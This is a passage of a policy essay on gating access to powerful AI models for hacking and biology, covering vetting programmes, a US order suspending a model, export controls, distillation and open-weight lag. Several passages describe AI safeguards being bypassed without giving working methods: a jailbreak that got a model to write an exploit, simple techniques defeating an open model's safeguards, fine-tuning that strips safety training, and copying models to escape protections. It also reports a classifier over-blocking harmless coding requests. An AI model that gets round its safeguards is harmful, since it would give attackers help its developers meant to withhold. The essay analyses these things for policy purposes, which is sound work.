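| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

All tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage and election interference. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof of purpose that it can check independently. A testing firm can show that it holds a recognised accreditation or is listed in a public register as having discovered a recent flaw. An in-house team needs proof of the company's security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government takes part in every Specialized Access review.

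The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and leaves the other safeguards in place. Approval for biology does not carry over to security, or vice versa, so the biology safeguards still apply to a penetration tester with a Mythos model. Someone who steals a security account therefore doesn't also get help with biological viruses.

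The biology programme has opened much more slowly. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, the programme had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government. Around the same time, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but those working in biology and chemistry still had to use its Opus models. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI similarly limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and it reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

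It makes sense to expand access more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. A security firm often has a public record of flaws it has found and clients it has served, and a defender who learns of a flaw can usually patch it, while people have no equivalent fix for a new virus. But the slower pace shuts out qualified virologists at institutions that neither company has approved.

### Who gets in and who is left out

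By June, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by early September. The figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's total includes people who have only the milder Blue access.

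The companies also differ over whom they trust. OpenAI's approved users include defence and law enforcement organisations. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. Anthropic also considers whether applicants' governments could force them to hand over access.

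The fear of misuse is reasonable, but restricting access by country also shuts out defenders who have done nothing wrong. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at launch, while Anthropic worked with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. A hospital outside the US may run the same software as an American one and face the same criminals.

Independent researchers can't apply for the tiers that cover exploit writing, however skilled they are. Small firms can qualify at Anthropic, but they need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm founded by two excellent testers would have to wait unless it already had an accreditation or a credited discovery. It would also need background checks and company-controlled devices. Cost is also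 a barrier for water utilities, local governments and small banks, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for such defenders.

Verification can also shut out honest users. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes losing Blue access after more than a month because of a technical fault. Support staff told the user to apply again, the new check rejected them, and staff said they could not restore the earlier result. One person's report can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows why applicants need access to a person who can correct the system's mistakes.

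Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. That is quick for a background check, but it may be too slow for a team with an intruder in its network. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that restrictions kept the people responding to the Hugging Face break-in from using leading models (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Security teams would do well to apply before they need access.

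Decisions about who gets access affect competition as well as safety. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with the best model may find flaws that a rival without it can't. Developers decide who gets access and also profit from selling it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it reviews the new application itself.

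A developer can reach more people by giving them a model's results without access to the model itself. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an exploit. The list would still help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code, but they would have to turn the flaws into exploits by other means. For a company that only wants its software repaired, this is probably better than direct access, since it doesn't have to secure an account that can use the model directly.

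### Stolen accounts, insiders and changed purposes

Every approved user is someone whom a criminal could rob, bribe or impersonate. If each of n organisations has the same independent chance q of losing control of its access in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking access, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for 40 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. A leak may be avoidable in a partner-only release, but those running a broad programme should expect one and be ready to detect it. Counting organisations also makes smaller schemes look safer than they are, since 40 organisations with 75 users each would have 3,000 people to monitor.

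Account security reduces the damage from stolen keys. Anthropic's Defense tier accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting API keys altogether. Under the seven-day limit, the hacker who ran a month-long campaign with stolen keys would have needed a new key every week. GPT‑6 Cyber goes further by accepting requests only from a list of permitted network addresses, so a stolen key is useless unless the thief can also send requests from inside the customer's network.

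Resale is harder to stop because the account holder cooperates. A company could pass the checks honestly and then relay requests from people who would fail them, much as the platform serving life scientists did with ordinary accounts. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each service a security firm sells. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the work, and the customer never sees the model's raw answers. A reseller could ignore these rules, but investigators could look for requests that seem to come from many unrelated clients rather than one team.

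An insider can pass checks on identity, employment and device. Background checks may exclude people with a record, and limiting the number of approved users leaves fewer people who could misuse their access. Goller argues that the most important controls belong in the customer's own systems, which can restrict what an AI agent can reach. OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set, but a dishonest employee can describe a victim's network as part of that scope. An employer that logs its agents' actions has a better chance of noticing this, because it knows which systems its staff are supposed to test.

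A user's purpose can also change after approval. A tester may fall out with a client, a new owner may buy the firm, or a government may demand the firm's help. Initial checks can't detect these later changes, and Anthropic can withdraw access in response only if something prompts it to review the user again. It could repeat the checks every year and after a change of ownership, but a user whose purpose had changed would still pass if their record was clean.

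Even at the outset, proof of identity is weak evidence of intent. The researchers whom Anthropic found redesigning toxins were experts, and a credential check would have confirmed it. With trusted access, the company would have known which institution was responsible for the work and whom to ask about it. That is an advantage over anonymous accounts, especially with users who could lose their careers, but it offers much less protection against a state programme whose scientists are doing what their employer wants.

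### Withholding a finding

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Both companies restricted access to the findings as well as the models behind them. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

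Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the people who maintain the program, wait for a repair and then publish. This is harder when the flaw is in a cryptographic algorithm, because many organisations have built the algorithm into products that they must update separately. Publishing the attack method early could help attackers long before most of those products are safe.

Withholding a method prevents people from getting it through a jailbreak or a stolen customer account, but they can still discover it. Two companies already did so independently, and others learned from the announcement that the method exists. Leaving out the algorithms' names makes the search harder, but it also means that a bank can't tell which of its systems are most exposed, so the best it can do is move all of them to the newer standards. Both companies rescheduled their own moves for the first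 half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

Secrecy also prevents most outside experts from checking the result. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Its confirmation gave organisations a reason to act on the warning without revealing the method to attackers.

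## When a government orders a restriction

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5 because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 running while it dealt with the report, but officials wanted it taken offline first. The case is therefore a rare public test of whether to restrict a model or repair its safeguards while it stays available.

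### From the release to the return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received an order that gave no details of the security concern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, as NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. That included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees.

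Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 every minute, and it lost access at 9:59 that evening.

On June 26 Lutnick waived Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, because it knew who the approved organisations were.

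Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30 in a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the same dates as the news reports.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The government had good reason to take a bypass seriously. Because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, only safeguards kept its users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Amazon's researchers had found a way past them, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. Officials couldn't know that evening how much more the model might do with the same method, and they could lift a suspension later but couldn't undo a successful attack.

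In his letter, Lutnick warned more specifically that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

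Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers no special advantage. When it later tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. If those tests are right, the bypass provided almost no uplift over other available models.

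Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had pointed the committee to the centre when it asked who assesses such risks.

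The published evidence favours Anthropic's position on uplift, but the company's tests don't show whether a more skilled attacker could have extended the bypass to more dangerous abilities. That worry was reasonable, because Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the same model.

### What rests on anonymous accounts

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order, and most of the accounts come from anonymous sources. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)). A person close to the company said that officials didn't beg, and that they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat. David Sacks,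 the president's adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem, which sources close to the company deny.

The most serious claim appeared in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, where officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If true, Anthropic's main defence would fail. But no evidence for the claim is public, and Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

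*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a different motive, citing one unnamed person. Officials reportedly acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation's access. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company, whose access Anthropic had revoked. According to Anthropic, the White House never mentioned Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5. A flaw in the safeguards alone does not explain why the order concerned foreigners, but a suspicion of Chinese access would.

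### What the suspension cost and what it prevented

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure counts everyone who could use it, and the company hasn't said how many did. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers lost only what Fable 5 offered beyond Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who had already built products on Fable 5 lost more. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

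The order also hurt trust in American suppliers. Bracy recounts in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

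Security teams approved for Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer, since Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access on June 30. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. It also quotes Stamos' complaint that the order set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired in the meantime. The number may be small, because the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, which many of the same partners already had.

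Anthropic acknowledged that after Fable 5's return, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. It gave no figure for the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also mentions complaints about blocked biology questions. These complaints are weaker evidence against the new classifier, because Fable 5 had blocked most biology questions since its launch.

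There is no public evidence that the suspension prevented any misuse. Neither side has described an attacker who used the bypass, and anyone who wanted the same help could have used another model that evening. The government may have secret evidence, particularly about China, that would change this assessment.

The order did have other results. Anthropic trained the new classifier within weeks and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests. The order probably sped this up. But a developer can replace a classifier without switching off the model, as Anthropic did in August when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic could also have sent a wider range of programming requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. That would have inconvenienced programmers but left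 the model available to everyone else.

### Other attempts to define what is restricted

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order that sets up voluntary vetting of models before release. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help the government choose those partners.

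The definition covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The executive order also says that its vetting section doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Commerce Department still required Anthropic to get a licence, using its separate powers over exports.

Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary route, and they were still working on it when OpenAI was ready to release GPT‑5.6 Sol. At the government's request, the company started with a limited preview on June 26, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). About 20 customers got access. OpenAI says it shared the participants' names with the government, while O'Brien's report for the Associated Press says the administration had approved them. A wider release followed in July.

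OpenAI had rated Sol below its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The preview also held back two cheaper models. One performed about as well as GPT‑5.5, which was already public, so limiting access to it could prevent little misuse. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders.

China's draft rules, published on October 16, 2026, would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Exports of 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and exports of the other 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained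 on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or key infrastructure. Those criteria concern what data a model was trained on and whom an agent serves, rather than what a criminal could do with the technology.

China's draft export controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases. Public comment ran until November 15, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). But EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that a requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect immediately.

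| Measure | What it covers | Who loses access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 order | Two named models, including use over the internet | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | The US Commerce Secretary |
| GPT‑5.6 preview | One family of models | Everyone except about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| June 2 executive order | Models above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Other users, for up to 30 days, if the developer takes part | The director of the National Security Agency |
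| China's draft | Listed technologies and models deployed abroad that contain them | Recipients abroad who lack a licence, or all of them if the technology is prohibited | The Chinese government |

The Chinese draft could keep foreigners from copying a technology, but a foreign fraudster could still use a Chinese chatbot remotely. The US order did stop remote use, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is generally not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to restrict remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it.

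Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. Taken literally, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out Anthropic's British and Canadian researchers. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) describes Jimmy Goodrich as an expert who favours export controls, but he called the order "not well thought-out".

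### How much evidence should be enough

A rule that any bypass justifies a recall would take every leading model off the market, because testers eventually find a way past every model's safeguards. Anthropic made this point on the night of the order. But waiting for proof of an attack would be too slow if the bypass did give users access to dangerous abilities.

One way to set a standard is to compare what a day of suspension costs with what it might prevent. Suspension is worthwhile while

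q · h > c,

where q is the chance that the bypass gives dangerous help people can't get elsewhere, h is the expected harm per day if it does, and c is the cost of a day without the model. Suppose c is $10 million and h is $500 million, both invented. Suspension then makes sense while q is above 2%. An official who has just seen a model write an exploit, and knows little else, could easily put q above that. Once testers have reproduced the exploit with several weaker models, q should fall a long way.

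Fairly thin evidence can justify a suspension of a few days, but a longer one needs better evidence. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". A better order would expire after a few days unless independent testers found that the bypass gave more help than models already available, or that they could extend it to do so. As more poorly guarded models come out, this comparison will make each new bypass look less important, so testers should also report what the help would let an attacker do, whether or not other models offer the same help.

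The evidence for restoring a model should address the concern that led to the restriction, and it is hard to tell whether it did in this case. The new classifier blocks the reported bypass technique almost every time, which shows that Anthropic repaired that weakness but doesn't show that a variation would fail. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, and Fox Business found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. If officials feared use by foreign military intelligence, the repair did not resolve that concern, because it did nothing to identify such users and foreigners regained access to Fable 5 without any check on nationality. The decision is easier to understand if the officials' real concern was the bypass.

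Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, but they can't tell from it what finding would get a model restricted.

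Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to control, so that all developers would face the same threshold. The executive order's threshold is classified, so although a developer may learn that its model has crossed it, customers and outside researchers can't check whether the government applied the same standard to competitors.

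## How long a restriction lasts and what it buys

A government can order one developer to withhold a model, but other developers will usually build something similar within months, and one of them may publish the weights. After that the restriction protects very little. Its value depends on how long it lasted and what people did in that time.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

The first developer to reach a new level of ability pays for the failed experiments along the way. Later developers know the level is reachable, and they can read published research, buy better chips for the same money, and train on the outputs of existing models.

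Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. The estimate excludes the cost of training, but people who download a model's weights pay only to run it. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier.

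In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Training frontier models takes ever larger computing clusters, so only a few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them. But each year, more people can afford a model with a given capability.

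If the cost of reaching an ability starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of k each year, someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln k

years. Take an ability that costs $1 billion at first and gets three times cheaper each year, both invented figures. A company with $10 million would have to wait about four years, and a gang with $100,000 more than eight. But neither has to wait that long if a developer that can already afford the training publishes the weights. In practice, then, a restriction often ends when the least cautious capable developer releases its model.

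### How far behind open-weight models are

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Raschka measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of general ability. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, and will drop when someone publishes a better open-weight model.

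The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, applied Epoch AI's index of hacking skill in October and found that the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad).

The two figures differ partly because they cover different models and months and come from different tests. The lag probably also depends on which ability is tested. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. But open-weight models don't always lag more in hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

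Longer tasks also tend to show a wider gap between open-weight and closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On a simulated 32-step attack, which requires planning and persistence as well as knowledge, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

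Developers can also tune a model for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* put open models' lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. For planning defences against hacking, three months is therefore a cautious estimate of the lag, and four to seven months is more realistic.

### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can catch up faster through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to companies doing it secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission. In its September 2026 report, it accuses seven Chinese developers of this and gives figures for five.

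| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Relayed some customers' requests in the same way and extracted Claude's reasoning |
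| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning for its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company. Anthropic competes with all seven, and its evidence comes mostly from its own investigations.

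The copiers wanted the reasoning because a student model can learn from it how to work through a problem, instead of just imitating the result. Distilled models don't inherit the original model's safeguards, and in Anthropic's research they could gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Fable. It gave up because Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker. Blocking harmful requests can therefore slow the spread of an ability, at least until the developer finds a less protected model to copy from. Anthropic now also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original.

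It is unclear how much of the catching up depends on distillation. A White House memorandum in April said that distilled models appear to match the original on selected tests but don't match its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. The newsletter Interconnects attributes Moonshot's Kimi K3 to competent work on data, algorithms and scale.

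GLM-5.3 is another reason to doubt that stopping distillation would stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, so Z.ai apparently matched one of them on this test without access to it.

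### Nonproliferation or adaptation

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for preventing the spread of weapons. As Toner describes their paper, they would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that could do catastrophic harm, and add safeguards that make models less useful for attacks. The usual argument for such a strategy is that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people, and that some terrorists will certainly try.

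Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks permanent restriction would fail, and would become more invasive as it failed. She imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, chip controls may work on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

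Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by training the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive tools into common software and planning how to recover from a major attack. She would lengthen the buffer with temporary restrictions and better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming.

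The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Toner approves of keeping the newest models private for a while, and she finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about what to do when the delay ends, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also favour preparation and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. If they are right, criminals may take a while to exploit a new AI ability, but hospitals and water companies may be just as slow to protect themselves.

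Toner concedes that her strategy could fail. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if society faces several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Even a single threat could be too much if defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

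### What defenders did with their head start

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of the buffer so far. Its partners got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, after a two-week delay for safety work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in one comparison, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

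The defenders therefore had less than five months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities.

Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

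Repairs were much slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In early November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September, so it listed roughly 26,000 findings and 200 fixes when GLM-5.3 became available for download.

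The ledger probably makes the project look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public register of software flaws, about twice the number of recorded fixes, so the ledger may be missing other repairs too. Some findings may also need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

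In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic won't release the details needed to check its results, and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The large companies may have used their head start well, since they control their own code and employ people to fix it, but outsiders can't tell. Many open-source projects evidently could not keep up.

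If repair is the slow step, finding flaws faster doesn't help much. Defenders close a flaw in time only if

f + r + i < T,

where f is the time to find it, r the time to write and test a repair, i the time until users install it, and T the length of the buffer. Suppose these steps take one, three and two months and the buffer lasts five. The defenders are a month late. Even if they found the flaw on the first day, they would only just reach the deadline, but halving the repair time would leave them two weeks to spare.

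Installation matters because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Firefox's developers publish changes to their code before users receive the update. In an October experiment, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn such unshipped fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The exploits would have required only one click from the victim. Software makers could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, and they would not need access to a restricted model to do so.

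According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the worst predictions, but a month is a short time, and a criminal who runs a model on private computers leaves no records with its developer.

### Defences against biological weapons

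Most biological defences take longer to build than software patches. DNA synthesis screening is one of the quicker ones. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This works no matter which AI model helped the customer, or whether any did. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, so screening works well only if nearly all suppliers do it.

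Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, building factories that can quickly produce new vaccines, and developing treatments that work against many viruses. She says she is no expert and offers these only as examples. A government can buy masks within months, but researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades. A buffer of four to seven months, which may be enough for a large software company to fix its products, would hardly affect that research.

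The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in hacking, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear uplift, so there may have been more time than the warning implied. Still, a restriction in biology would have to last for years to allow time for the slower countermeasures. If it can't, screening and protective equipment will have to provide most of the protection in the meantime.

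### Whether restricting open weights can backfire

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can reduce safety if people have no supervised alternative, because they will turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. US prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, so in many other countries an open-weight model may be the only capable model people can run themselves.

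Closed models also have weaknesses. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The proposed remedy is to move the controls into the chips, which would keep verifiable records of what they run and limit large jobs that lack approval.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that total misuse rises as a result. An employee using a banned chatbot to write a report is different from a terrorist seeking to cause harm, and a restriction that some attackers evade may still stop others. A company can fix a flaw it discovers in its fine-tuning service, but it can't recall published weights. Control through chips would require much of the monitoring that Toner fears, and Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the control features are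 a problem.

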